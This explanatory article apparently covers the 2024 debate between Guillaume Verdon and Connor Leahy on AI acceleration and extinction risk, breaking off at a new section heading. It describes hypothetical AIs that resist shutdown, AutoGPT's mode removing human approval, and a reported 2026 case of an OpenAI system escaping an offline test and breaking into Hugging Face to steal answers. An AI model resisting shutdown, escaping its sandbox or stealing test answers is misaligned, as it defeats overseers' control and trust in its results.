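# The 2024 debate between Guillaume Verdon ("Beff Jezos") and Connor Leahy

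## The speakers, the occasion and the course of the debate

On 3 February 2024 the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk released *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*, a three-hour debate between Guillaume Verdon and Connor Leahy about how far humanity should restrain technology. Verdon, a Canadian physicist, founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022. Its supporters believe that faster technological progress, especially in artificial intelligence, is good and that nobody should restrain it. Leahy runs Conjecture, an AI safety company, and regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The two camps had by then spent most of a year trading insults online, and long, civil arguments between them were fairly rare.

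### The two speakers

Verdon studied mathematics and physics at McGill University and earned a master's degree at the University of Waterloo's Institute for Quantum Computing in 2017. At Google he worked on quantum machine learning, the attempt to run learning algorithms on quantum computers, and contributed to TensorFlow Quantum, Google's software for this work. In 2022 he and Trevor McCourt founded Extropic, a start-up that designs AI chips around thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. Extropic announced $14.1 million in early funding in December 2023.

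Verdon's second career began as a way to relieve his loneliness. In AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos*, he recalled that secrecy around his work at Google kept him from mixing much with colleagues, so he started holding live audio conversations on Twitter, often at three in the morning, to find people who thought as he did. He gave a more philosophical account in another such conversation, preserved as diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). He said that physicists and mathematicians can reason themselves into nihilism, because nothing seems to have a point if the universe is going to run down anyway. He overcame his own nihilism by thinking about the forces that had produced life and intelligence, which became the basis of the movement's physical argument for growth.

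In May 2022 Verdon and three others, all under pseudonyms, published the newsletter that launched e/acc. His was Beff Jezos, after Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and most writing about the debate still calls him Jezos. He has admitted that the first announcement was partly a joke, according to *Tech Strikes Back*, a New Atlantis essay somewhat sympathetic to the movement. E/acc still caught on, and the investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, were among those who added "e/acc" to their online profiles.

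On 1 December 2023 Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon. Analysts at the University of Colorado Denver's National Center for Media Forensics had matched the account holder's voice to Verdon's, and the magazine defended the disclosure as a matter of public interest. Fortune (2023) noted later that month that few people had known his identity before then. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and is one of Verdon's sharper critics, condemned Forbes in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* (2023) and reported that he had yet to see anyone defend the article. Verdon confirmed the story, promoted Extropic, and told his followers that he could now use his credentials to support the movement. By the end of the month he had appeared under his own name on Lex Fridman's podcast.

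Leahy co-founded and for a time led EleutherAI, a collective of researchers, many of them volunteers, that trained large language models and published them for anyone to use. At Conjecture he worked on controlling such systems. He expected existing methods to produce AI powerful enough to transform the world within the lifetime of people now alive, without a major scientific breakthrough. Machine Learning Street Talk billed him as "the world's second-most famous AI doomer" (the first presumably being Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). "Doomer" is a mostly mocking name for someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to kill or disempower humanity.

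Both men ran companies that would benefit if people accepted their arguments. Verdon's company, Extropic, would gain from urgent demand for AI hardware, and Leahy's company, Conjecture, would gain from greater concern about AI safety. These interests are not evidence against either man's argument, and each man's views seem too elaborate to be mere marketing.

### What the two camps were quarrelling about

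The quarrel stems from the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Those who fear AGI mostly fear a failure of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity want. In Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, Leahy gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It will go through the wall and over the cat, because nobody told it to care about either. It will also stop anyone who tries to switch it off, since it cannot fetch coffee when it is off. The robot doesn't need consciousness or a will to live to behave this way, only a goal and enough ability to recognize what stands in the way.

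The coffee robot breaks a wall, but Leahy and others see an existential risk in a system far more capable than people, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared humans to chimpanzees, which are in zoos because a more intelligent species had other goals. His remarks appear in *The techno-optimists and doomsdayers inside Silicon Valley's most dangerous AI debate*, a December 2023 CNBC primer reprinted by NBC Chicago. Bourgon thought AI could reach catastrophic levels as early as 2030, and he wanted governments to be ready to halt development indefinitely until the leading developers could show that their systems were safe.

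People in e/acc generally thought this risk was negligible and said that, if it did exist, many competing AIs in a free market would contain it better than a government could. The founding newsletter emphasized abundance for every living person, as well as new forms of life and awareness in silicon.

These positions had existed for a while without much contact until three events in 2023 brought them into conflict. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, signed it. In May leading figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. e/acc supporters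 saw this as a loss of nerve among the people who should have been most eager to build, and some suspected that the big laboratories wanted regulation because it would burden smaller rivals. Andreessen responded in October with his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", in which he called deaths that faster AI could have prevented a form of murder. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) presented him and the signatories of the May statement as the two poles of the argument.

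Then in November the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. CNBC interpreted this as a fight between people who wanted speed and people who wanted caution, though the board's public complaint had been about Altman's candour. Mowshowitz thought that online argument, already bad, became much worse in the following weeks. The favourite insult was now "decel", short for decelerationist.

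Labels such as "decelerationist" made the two sides look further apart than they were. The New Atlantis reported that Verdon and his co-founder, the pseudonymous Bayeslord, had repeatedly said they supported work on alignment. They objected to using fear as the guide to technology. On the other side, Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky favoured nuclear power and most other new technologies, but made an exception for AI.

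### How the debate came about

Verdon had argued about AI safety in public group discussions before, while still anonymous. He and Bayeslord appeared in March 2023 on Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023), and that September a group of e/acc figures debated a critic in a live audio session on X. The critic later started a podcast, Doom Debates, and released the recording there as *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (2025).

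A debate against one opponent took longer to arrange. The fullest account comes from Mowshowitz, who was not a neutral observer. He writes that Verdon had already backed out of a debate with Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher. In December 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered to debate Verdon, who refused and accused Patel of being motivated by cryptocurrency money. Patel then proposed a live-streamed debate without a moderator, so that nobody could complain of unfair treatment. Verdon refused again and said he would debate Leahy instead. Nobody had yet named a moderator for that debate, and bettors on a prediction market put the chance of it happening at 83%.

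Yudkowsky doubted that there was anything to debate. He thought he and Verdon more or less agreed on what would happen if people built AI as fast as they could, and differed only over whether to call the result terrible or good. Mowshowitz agreed, but several of his readers did not. They quoted passages from e/acc's manifesto suggesting that Verdon wanted and expected conscious minds to flourish, whatever they were made of. If these readers were right, a debate could address a factual disagreement about what competition among AIs would produce, as well as a clash of values.

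### The recording and its contents

The published description of the debate mentions no motion. Machine Learning Street Talk announced only the broad subjects of technology, AI policy and human values. The moderator let the two men question each other and rarely stepped in.

The programme, whose presenters have included Tim Scarfe, worked on the debate with the Society Library, which makes charts, called argument maps, that break a discussion into separate claims and show which claims support or oppose others. Paying subscribers could hear an interview with Leahy and his colleague Daniel Clothiaux from before the debate, and one with both debaters from after it. On 21 April 2024 the programme released much of this material publicly as Machine Learning Street Talk's *Connor Leahy* (2024), eighty minutes of interviews and behind-the-scenes footage from the day, with a further conversation with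 Verdon at the end. In a disclaimer, the hosts said they endorsed neither e/acc nor the belief that AGI agents threaten human existence, and considered both views "quite extreme".

The recording is the only complete record of the debate in general circulation. The podcast app Metacast offers its users a transcript, but no open one appears to exist. The most detailed written guide is a set of about eighty time-stamped notes that Mowshowitz took while listening, interleaved with his own replies. He shares Leahy's fear of extinction. Remarks that appear in print only in his notes, or in another listener's, are paraphrases and may omit qualifications.

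The chapter list comes from the programme itself. The table gives times for the audio version. In the video, every chapter after the introduction starts five minutes and nine seconds later.

| Starts at | Chapter | Minutes (rounded) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0:05:08 | Should any tech be banned? | 16 |
| 0:20:39 | Leaded gasoline | 8 |
| 0:28:57 | False vacuum collapse method? | 6 |
| 0:34:56 | What if there are dangerous aliens? | 2 |
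| 0:36:56 | Risk tolerances | 3 |
| 0:39:26 | Optimizing for growth vs value | 13 |
| 0:52:38 | Is vs ought | 10 |
| 1:02:29 | AI discussion | 5 |
| 1:07:38 | War / global competition | 3 |
| 1:11:02 | Open source F16 designs | 10 |
| 1:20:37 | Offense vs defense | 8 |
| 1:28:49 | Morality / value | 15 |
| 1:43:34 | What would Connor do | 7 |
| 1:50:36 | Institutions / regulation | 36 |
| 2:26:41 | Competition vs. regulation dilemma | 6 |
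| 2:32:50 | Existential risks and future planning | 9 |
| 2:41:46 | Conclusion and reflection | to the end |

Some of these titles need explanation. Leaded gasoline poisoned people for decades while companies sold it legally. A false vacuum is a hypothetical state of the universe that looks stable but could collapse into a lower-energy state, destroying everything in its path. Leahy used it to press Verdon on what e/acc's talk of energy committed him to. "Is vs ought" refers to the philosopher David Hume's point that statements about how things are do not by themselves imply how they should be. The F-16 is an American fighter jet whose designs raise the question of whether the openness that programmers value in software should extend to weapons.

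The chapter on AI begins after an hour and lasts five minutes, which is surprisingly short for a debate between two people famous for their views on AI. The subject surely came up elsewhere, since chapter titles are only a rough guide, but the first hour was mainly about general principles and extreme cases, with Leahy asking most of the questions and Verdon answering. The chapter on Leahy's own proposals doesn't begin until an hour and forty-three minutes in. The discussion of institutions and regulation that follows is by far the longest chapter, at thirty-six minutes, or about a fifth of the debate.

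## Verdon's case: growth, markets and dispersed power

Leahy asked most of the questions in the first hour, so the recording is a poor place to find an orderly account of Verdon's argument. Verdon and Bayeslord had hastily written it down in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022). Verdon gave a fuller and friendlier account in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, released five weeks before the debate (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). Part of his case rests on physics, but the rest concerns competition and power and does not depend on the physics being right.

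### From heat to markets

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a system's visible state, and it tends to rise in an isolated system. Living things can build and maintain order because they are not isolated. They take in free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do useful work, and give off waste heat, which raises the entropy of their surroundings by more than building order lowers their own. Physicists call the irreversible conversion of free energy into waste heat "dissipation".

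Verdon took his account of life from Jeremy England, a physicist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2013 England worked out a minimum for the entropy that anything produces when it copies itself. One bacterium readily becomes two, but nobody sees two bacteria merge back into one and the food they ate. The minimum is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the rate at which the thing copies itself and the rate at which copies turn back into their ingredients. If copying is a thousand times faster than the reverse, each copy must produce at least 6.9 units of entropy. The unit is Boltzmann's constant, which links temperature to energy at the scale of single molecules.

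England then proposed a broader idea, dissipative adaptation. In a mixture of molecules under a steady source of energy such as sunlight, a clump occasionally absorbs enough energy to rearrange itself, then sheds that energy as heat. Having lost the energy, it cannot easily go back. Arrangements that absorb energy well take more of these one-way steps, so after a long time the matter may look as if someone had fitted it to its energy source.

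How one-way a step is follows from a theorem that Gavin Crooks proved in 1999. In words, the more entropy a process produces, the less likely it is to run backwards, and the odds against the reversal grow exponentially. As a formula:

P(forward, +σ) / P(reverse, −σ) = e^(σ/k)

Here σ is the total entropy produced in the system and its surroundings, k is Boltzmann's constant and e is about 2.718. P(forward, +σ) is the probability that the process produces that much entropy when run forwards. P(reverse, −σ) is the probability that the same process, driven in the opposite order, reduces entropy by the same amount. Physicists have tested the theorem by pulling single RNA molecules apart and letting them refold.

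If a process produces 10 units of entropy (σ/k = 10), it is e^10, or about 22,000, times more likely than its reverse. Ten units is a tiny amount, equivalent at body temperature to about half the energy a cell gets from splitting one molecule of ATP, its chemical fuel. For an event as large as an egg breaking, the ratio of the two probabilities is too big to write out, which is why broken eggs do not reassemble.

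Verdon and Bayeslord concluded from this work that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it into more entropy. Crooks proved much less than this, since his theorem relates a process to its own reverse and does not rank different futures by the heat they give off. Ranking them would also require knowing how easily matter can reach each future and how long each lasts. For example, a forest fire releases in an afternoon the energy that trees took decades to store, yet forests are widespread and fires do not last. The physics supports the more modest claim that where free energy flows steadily, structures that use it are unsurprising and, once formed, hard to undo.

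Verdon needed the bolder claim because much of his later argument depended on it. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* describes evolution as a special case of dissipative adaptation, since matter that replicates well also burns more free energy. It treats intelligence as the same process on a shorter timescale, because an animal that recognizes patterns can find food without waiting for its descendants to evolve. In this account, people then form "meta-organisms" such as companies and states, which compete for resources, and capital flows to those that prove useful to civilization as a whole. Verdon and Bayeslord therefore called capitalism a form of intelligence, an idea they traced to the philosopher Nick Land, an earlier accelerationist.

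### Growth as the goal

Verdon concluded from this account of what tends to happen that people should help the process along. In the debate, Leahy challenged him on whether physics can justify any goal. Verdon measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev devised in 1964 to classify civilizations by the power they use. A type I civilization uses as much power as all the sunlight that strikes the Earth, type II the whole output of the sun, and type III that of a galaxy. Humanity now uses roughly 20 trillion watts, and the Earth receives about 170,000 trillion. Reaching type I would therefore require energy use to grow about 8,500-fold, which would take some three centuries at 3% a year. Reaching type II would require a further two-billion-fold increase.

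An early e/acc newsletter that Fridman read aloud in the interview listed four nearer-term goals: harnessing more energy, at first mainly through nuclear fission; promoting human flourishing through larger populations and economic growth; creating AGI; and developing transport to other planets and stars.

Verdon preferred energy to happiness as a measure because, he said, energy is objective and offers few ways to cheat. He contrasted this view with effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with available resources, whose name e/acc parodies. He told Fridman that effective altruists try to maximize pleasure and minimize suffering, though only some of them do. Anyone who took this goal seriously, he said, would end up with people wired to machines that make them feel good while they decay.

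But a civilization could easily cheat on that measure by boiling lakes. Verdon has since found a better one. He described it in an interview that the physicist Steve Hsu recorded for a documentary film and released as Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. The interview appears to date from June 2026, because Verdon refers to a clash between the American government and Anthropic over the models Fable and Mythos as that week's news. He multiplied the power a civilization uses by the intelligence it gets from each watt, and called the product, total intelligence, the ultimate good. Boiling lakes wouldn't raise total intelligence, but calculating it requires measuring intelligence, which is hardly easier than measuring happiness. Verdon's company, Extropic, hopes to sell intelligence per watt.

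Another difficulty is that a movement seems unnecessary if growth is inevitable. Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, quotes the manifesto's claim that the engine of technology and capital "cannot be stopped". Verdon's answer relies on what he calls hyperstition, a belief that helps to make itself true. He thinks growth will win in the long run, but that pessimists can delay it and optimists can bring it forward. In the Manifold interview he also argued that his opponents make disaster more likely by dwelling on it, as when researchers explore dangerous viruses and one escapes. The virus example partly supports his argument, because the research creates the hazard, but it gives no reason to think that an existing danger goes away when people stop thinking about it.

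### Why many competitors beat one planner

A reader who rejects all the physics can still accept Verdon's argument for competition. The argument is that nobody knows in advance which technology, law or custom will work best, so a society should try many. Verdon described research to Fridman as a search in which every graduate student or hobbyist with access to AI is one more searcher. A central planner, however clever, can look in only a few places. He made the same point to Hsu using the computer science terms exploitation (using the best option found so far) and exploration (trying others in case one is better). A society that only exploits may do well until its circumstances change.

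Verdon and Bayeslord supported this with a theorem of Ronald Fisher, the British statistician and geneticist, under which a population's average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness among its members. Suppose half the capital in an industry is in firms that shrink by half each year, and half is in firms that grow by half. Average growth is zero in the first year, but by the end of it three-quarters of the capital is in the growing firms, so average growth rises to 25%. If every firm had been identical and stagnant, average growth would have stayed at zero. The result depends on the faster-growing firms continuing to grow faster, and "fitness" here means only whatever makes a firm grow, which may include practices that harm other people.

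Verdon and Bayeslord also argued that central planners work from crude models of society, that information degrades on its way up to them, and that society is too chaotic to steer. Even a government that watched everybody would have to reduce what it saw to terms its officials could understand. In a 2023 conversation with Marc Andreessen, preserved on diyhpl.us, Verdon gave the pandemic as an example. He said China chose one approach for the whole country, while American states tried different policies and learned from one another, and so did less economic damage. He offered no figures, and a full comparison would have to include the more than one million Americans who had died.

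Verdon drew another argument from quantum computing, his old profession. Quantum computers are fragile, so engineers spread each piece of information over many parts to keep damage to one part from destroying it. Verdon wants society to spread power in the same way, because people make mistakes and others can corrupt or buy them. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he cited the then-recent crisis at OpenAI, where a few board members had nearly brought down the organization.

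Hsu raised what is probably the best objection. He said that people who fear AI would gladly have as much variety as possible, provided that the chance of an outcome disastrous for humans stayed as low as possible. Verdon replied that this is impossible because great inventions and disasters come from the same rare extremes, so preventing one also prevents the other. That may be true of a ban on an entire field. But variety works in his own examples of firms and states because each failure is small and others survive to learn from it. When a company goes bankrupt, for example, the rest of the market survives. The conclusion depends on whether a failed experiment with powerful AI would also stay small.

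### Extinction and the danger he fears more

When Fridman asked Verdon for the probability that AI will eventually kill all or most people, he refused to give one. He said an honest figure would require surveying every possible future, but people mostly imagine the frightening ones because evolution favored fear. He also argued that small uncertainties grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so forecasts soon become worthless. When others offered him figures, he asked them to list every step leading to catastrophe and give a probability for each. He usually found a step he considered physically impossible or very unlikely.

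The demand is reasonable, but Verdon does not hold himself to it. In the same interview he said that the laws of physics make a better and grander future statistically likely, and he rated tyranny through AI as much more probable than a scenario like *The Terminator*. A physicist can defend the first forecast by arguing that we can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. But a general trend towards growth does not imply that humans will be part of what grows.

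Verdon also doubted that a machine that reached human level would improve itself very quickly and then learn to assemble matter atom by atom, as some people who fear AI expect. He had spent nearly a decade applying AI to the engineering of matter, and he believed it was much harder than they supposed. However clever the machine was, he thought, it would need a great many experiments, or accurate simulations that take a lot of computing power. He expected steady exponential growth without a sudden leap.

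Verdon also argued that customers would keep AI tame. He told Fridman that companies run the models people find useful, and compared this selection to the way people turned wolves into dogs. He thought whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, so buyers would avoid unreliable products and their demand would give rise to independent auditors. Fridman raised the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's opposing view that natural selection will favour AIs over humans. Verdon answered that humans and AI make a powerful combination, and that it wasn't clear to him that pure AI would displace it. The comparison with dogs is comforting only as long as people do the selecting, and dog breeders were always cleverer than their dogs, which may not be true of people and future AI.

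Verdon's support for alignment is consistent with this view. In *grimes v. e/acc*, an informal transcript of a March 2023 audio discussion with the musician Grimes, he said that as an engineer he naturally wanted AI that worked for humans. He objected to large companies that he suspected were using well-meaning safety advocates to get the regulation they wanted.

Concentrated power was the AI danger Verdon took most seriously. If only a few companies and the government had advanced AI, he told Fridman, they could rule everybody else, and might even convince the public that AI had never existed. He saw many examples in history of people abusing too much power. His remedy was a rough balance, in which openly available models stay close behind the best private ones and nobody gains a large lead. He worried about hardware for the same reason. Nvidia dominated the design of AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan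 made them, and ASML supplied the machines for making them, so whoever captured one of these companies would have power over the whole field. He and Leahy debated at length how far to trust regulators and how much to release openly.

### Whether people would still be there

Some of Verdon's critics suspected that he would be content for AI to replace humanity, and his writing had given them grounds. He and Bayeslord wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and that consciousness will have to move into something other than living tissue to spread to the stars. They likened attachment to the human form to the old belief that the Earth was the centre of the universe. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes a post in which he wrote, "We're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us." He had told Fridman that talk of a god was partly a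 game, and that e/acc's supporters enjoyed leaving people unsure whether it was serious. This deliberate ambiguity makes the posts poor evidence of his views.

Verdon's other statements suggest a more humane view. One of the four goals is more people, and Verdon told Fridman that he felt a responsibility to the future humans whom a larger civilization could support. He thought it most likely that people would augment themselves with AI and live alongside other AI that had no connection to biology. He also called consciousness precious. He and Bayeslord dismissed the worry that the future might belong to "zombies", meaning intelligent machines with no inner experience, arguing that conscious minds would outcompete such machines. Much depends on this prediction, but they supported it only by asserting that zombies would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage.

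Hsu asked what Verdon would say to someone who accepts the trend towards greater intelligence but thinks nothing could make up for the loss of human beings. Verdon said he understood the wish for humans to survive, because genes that did not make their carriers want to persist would have died out. Still, he thought people should look beyond their own position to the whole. He argued that if humans stay exactly as they are, they will gradually become unfit for a changing world, and if they change quickly, they will lose much of what they were. He expected humans to alter their genes with the help of AI and to merge with machines, and he expected purely artificial minds to exist too. He was at peace with all of this.

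This does not amount to wanting people dead. Verdon predicts that humans will survive, but he never makes their survival a condition of growth. Little in his stated values would make it a disaster if conscious machines carried on without humans. Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz were therefore right that their values really differ from Verdon's. The readers who disagreed with them were also right, because Verdon expects the race to build AI to turn out much better than Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz do.

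### What has changed since the debate

Verdon's main aims are the same as before. By the end of 2024 he was promoting a "Second Amendment for AI", named after the American right to bear arms. He said in the Manifold interview that people should have a right to own the computing power that AI needs, so that no central body can decide what everyone may think. He also wants the constitutional protection of speech to cover what machines write, an idea he had already raised with Fridman.

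Verdon gave Hsu a blunter version of his case against restraint, which he sums up as "accelerate or die". He argued that if one part of the world slows down and another does not, the faster part will dominate. A limit would therefore have to be global to work, and any body strong enough to enforce it would attract the people who should never have such power. Verdon imagined this body policing every computer in every basement, but his own worry about Nvidia, TSMC and ASML suggests that it might need to watch far fewer places.

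Verdon said that he used to favour pure decentralization but now thinks some balance with central authority is necessary. In his view, little information reaches the top of a society, so those at the top should impose only a few simple controls, as when the Federal Reserve sets a single interest rate. Some regulation of AI might eventually fit this pattern, but he opposes any until people understand the technology better.

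Verdon's argument from physics has also changed. In 2022 he and Bayeslord wrote that converting free energy into entropy faster was, thermodynamically speaking, "more optimal". In the Manifold interview he relied more on the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who explains living things as systems that last by predicting their surroundings and avoiding harmful surprises, and he spoke of maximizing how long civilization persists. This is an improvement, because the earlier standard would count a forest fire as a success for converting energy quickly. The new goal is also less closely tied to speed, and his opponents dispute whether building AI as fast as possible would help a civilization last longer.

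Verdon also told Hsu that people who fear AI imagine machines as greedy humans, but that present systems have little or no interest in their own survival. He conceded that this might change if engineers made AIs that persist, and warned that people who then tried to unplug such AIs or bomb their data centres would provoke the war they feared. His argument concerns machines that value their own existence, whereas Leahy's coffee-fetching robot would resist being switched off without any such wish.

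## Leahy's case: human values, alignment and limits on competition

Leahy explained his argument at length in June 2023, when Spencer Greenberg interviewed him for Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* Like Malo Bourgon, he pointed to the power that intelligence gives humans over chimpanzees. He argued that companies are building machines that will probably become more intelligent than humans, and that nobody knows how to make them care about people. He concluded that unless somebody solves this problem first, people will lose control of the world and, probably within a few years, their lives.

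### From intelligence to extinction

Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy, materials and knowledge, and with nobody interfering. Leahy asked Greenberg to imagine an AI that, for no good reason, likes building obelisks. It digs up mountains for stone, and people object. Their nuclear weapons make them a serious obstacle, so the AI gets rid of them. It need not hate them to do this, just as dam builders need not hate the ants in the valley they flood.

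Greenberg replied that people don't behave this way. The owner of a paperclip factory would not end all life to make more paperclips. Leahy gave two reasons. Most people stop after a moderate effort, whereas developers train AI to get the highest score it can. He compared AI to speedrunners, hobbyists who spend years finding ways to finish a video game slightly faster. Most people also dislike hurting others, and the law restrains many of the rest. An Olympic athlete would not destroy the world for a gold medal, but would step on an ants' nest for one. Leahy accepted that a machine could have similar scruples or be lazy, but said that nobody knew how to build one that reliably had either trait.

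The comparison with speedrunners is the weakest part of this argument. Training a system to score highly on many tasks does not necessarily give it a single goal that it pursues without limit. An assistant whose job ends when it has answered a question gains little from owning a mountain. The argument is stronger for systems that people send out with open-ended instructions, and Leahy already had an example of such a system.

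AutoGPT, a program popular in 2023, turned OpenAI's GPT-4 from a chatbot into a simple agent by running it in a loop. Leahy once told it to do an impressive piece of science. The program prompted GPT-4 for a list of steps, ran the web search GPT-4 proposed, and fed back the results with a request for the next action. GPT-4 chose a page about cancer, saved a note on a promising class of compounds, and continued. By default the user approved each command, but a "continuous mode" removed that check. AutoGPT's example goal for new users was to make as much money as possible.

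Leahy said he expected the world to end through systems like AutoGPT, though not AutoGPT itself, which was too unreliable. Because of these systems, he also changed his answer to people who say someone can always switch off a dangerous AI. He used to give the example of a coffee-fetching robot that stops anyone who reaches for its switch. Now he thought people would not even try, because companies would depend on the systems for profit and hobbyists would be running copies at home.

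Leahy disliked describing exactly how AI would kill everyone, because critics tend to find one implausible detail and dismiss the whole danger. He preferred to ask what would happen if someone ran a thousand copies of a tireless AI with no conscience, as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, and told them to make money. Greenberg thought they could plausibly make a billion dollars, use it to run a hundred thousand copies, and then build an army of drones. Leahy could not say what they would do, just as he could not predict which moves Magnus Carlsen would use to beat him at chess. But taking over the world, unlike winning at chess, would require the slow experiments that Verdon emphasized as well as thought.

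In August 2026 Leahy cited a real incident involving an OpenAI system. According to *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming* (Ashby, 2026), a podcast host's summary of a conversation with Leahy, the system was struggling with a test on a computer cut off from the internet. It found a previously unknown software flaw, escaped, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers. The incident supports Leahy's claim that a system may do serious harm merely to finish a task. It is weaker evidence that such systems would try to displace humanity, since this one apparently broke in only to get the answers.

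### Machines that nobody understands

Leahy said engineers had "basically no idea" what an AI was going to do, which made alignment more urgent. Engineers grow a neural network by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than writing it line by line like ordinary software. They cannot say what most of the numbers mean. OpenAI's talented staff tried hard to stop ChatGPT from saying offensive things, but Twitter users got around their efforts within hours.

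Leahy agreed with the common objection that a truly intelligent machine would know its owner didn't want it to run over the cat, but said that it might not care. ChatGPT could explain well what its makers wanted, and then behave quite differently when a user found the right prompt.

Conjecture hoped to avoid the problem with cognitive emulation, or CoEm, a plan for software that would solve problems only in the ways people do. When a user asks a language model to explain its work, the explanation may have little to do with how the model produced it. A CoEm system would record its actual reasoning so that a person could check every step. Leahy thought this was possible because human engineering already works this way. He did not understand his whole computer, but each part had an engineer who could explain it. Greenberg pointed out that scientists often get ideas by intuition and justify them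 afterwards. Leahy largely agreed, and said neural networks could supply some of the intuition as long as the whole system did not depend on it.

Even a successful CoEm system would not be aligned. It would follow harmful instructions as readily as good ones, and Leahy feared that if it leaked, someone would remove its limits and everyone would die. He therefore wanted its developers to stop publishing, guard it like a state secret, and use it for research on real alignment. He admitted that he did not know how to build an aligned system, or even where to start.

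### What Leahy wants to protect

Leahy wants people to survive but doesn't claim that their survival serves some larger purpose. In a 2023 debate with the programmer George Hotz, he said he wanted his friends to be alive in twenty or fifty years and had no universal quantity to maximize. He hoped for a world in which people trade and then spend their share on whatever they find beautiful. Machine Learning Street Talk lists a distinction between what is true, how to decide, and what one finds beautiful among the topics of his interviews on the day of the Verdon debate.

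Some people say it might be for the best if AI replaced humanity. Leahy told Greenberg that most of them are unhappy and don't mean it, and that anyone who does mean it is his enemy. This will not persuade someone who really values intelligence above people. But most people share Leahy's starting point, and he makes human survival a condition of progress, which Verdon never does.

Leahy saw no reason to expect competition to meet that condition. He told Hotz that, by default, many superintelligent machines would fight or cooperate with one another and ignore people. Farmers keep chickens because they want the meat, and would stop if they found a better source. Horses did badly once people no longer needed them for transport. A market likewise rewards AI for serving people only while people have something to pay with or can enforce the rules.

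Leahy told Greenberg that society is stable partly because nobody is overwhelmingly stronger than everybody else. If Superman were real and wanted to dig up the mountains, no court could stop him. Leahy objects that the balance of power Verdon wants would be among machines, with people too weak to take part.

### The debate with George Hotz

Hotz, who became famous for hacking the iPhone and the PlayStation 3, debated Leahy for ninety minutes on Machine Learning Street Talk. He was in some ways a more useful opponent than Verdon because he accepted most of Leahy's premises, including that machines would surpass people and that intelligence was obviously dangerous. He feared that a single person or small group would have superintelligence when he did not. Hotz said that one farmer rules many chickens because he is cleverer, and that anyone whom governments keep away from powerful AI will be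 in the chickens' position. He wanted developers to release AI openly and no organization to control more than half the world's computing power, so that an AI of his own could defend him against other people's.

Leahy agreed that a small group might use AI for terrible purposes. He thought a controllable superintelligence in the hands of a sadist could be worse than extinction. But he did not expect anybody to gain that control, because it depended on first solving a technical problem. An AI in Hotz's room could protect Hotz only if someone had already worked out how to make it do so. Hotz thought this problem had no solution, so people could only treat AI kindly and hope. Leahy thought a group of very capable people might solve it in about ten years.

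Hotz also denied that powerful systems seek power by default. He argued that humans crave power because of how they evolved, and that AI has a different history. Leahy answered that for a wide range of goals, the best plans involve keeping more options open. By this argument, a machine without human cravings could still seek power because it would help the machine reach its goals. Hotz replied that he sought power himself, but other people constantly thwarted him. Leahy said that someone a hundred times cleverer would probably succeed.

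Each man had ten minutes for an opening statement. The argument soon turned to whether people could agree to hold back AI. Hotz said this would take an unbelievable degree of tyranny, and that he would rather die. Verdon also fears such tyranny, but he disputes much more of the case that AI is dangerous than Hotz does.

### Peace as something people built

Leahy answered Hotz's pessimism about cooperation by pointing out that human strangers share rooms all the time, whereas adult male chimpanzees from rival bands are likely to fight when they meet. He had also recently seen a video of one politician screaming in another's face in a parliament, and was struck that nobody threw a punch. He thought somebody probably would have a couple of centuries ago.

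Leahy told Greenberg that human intelligence lies largely outside the brain. People can hold only a few ideas in mind at once, so they rely on writing, tools and institutions. Hundreds of thousands of people may contribute to one computer, but only because they have simple ways of passing on what they know. If cooperation depends on such inventions, people can improve it by inventing better ones. Neglect can also ruin it, and Leahy stressed that the comforts he enjoyed existed because earlier generations had worked for them.

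For this reason he had little patience with AI developers who said competition forced them to continue. He said they could stop, and that if they couldn't agree to, governments existed for such cases. He compared an executive who believes his product has a 10% or 20% chance of killing everyone to a drunk driver whose keys other people should take away.

Governments also need to know that the public will support them. Leahy called this common knowledge, meaning that voters think AI is dangerous, politicians know they do, and voters know that politicians know. This is why he values plain speaking so highly. In a late 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Leahy and Gabe, a co-author who gave only his first name, accused many people in AI safety of lying by publicly supporting milder measures while privately wanting all progress towards AGI to stop. One reader answered that someone who wants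 a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15. Another suspected that many of the supposed liars just disagreed with Leahy. Both replies are fair, but open statements would at least show how many people wanted progress to stop.

Leahy's examples are encouraging, but most come from places where people share laws and police, which rival states do not. He himself complained that governments reacted far too late to Covid, despite twenty years of warnings. He claimed only that coordination on AI was possible, and would not call himself optimistic.

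### From a pause to a ban
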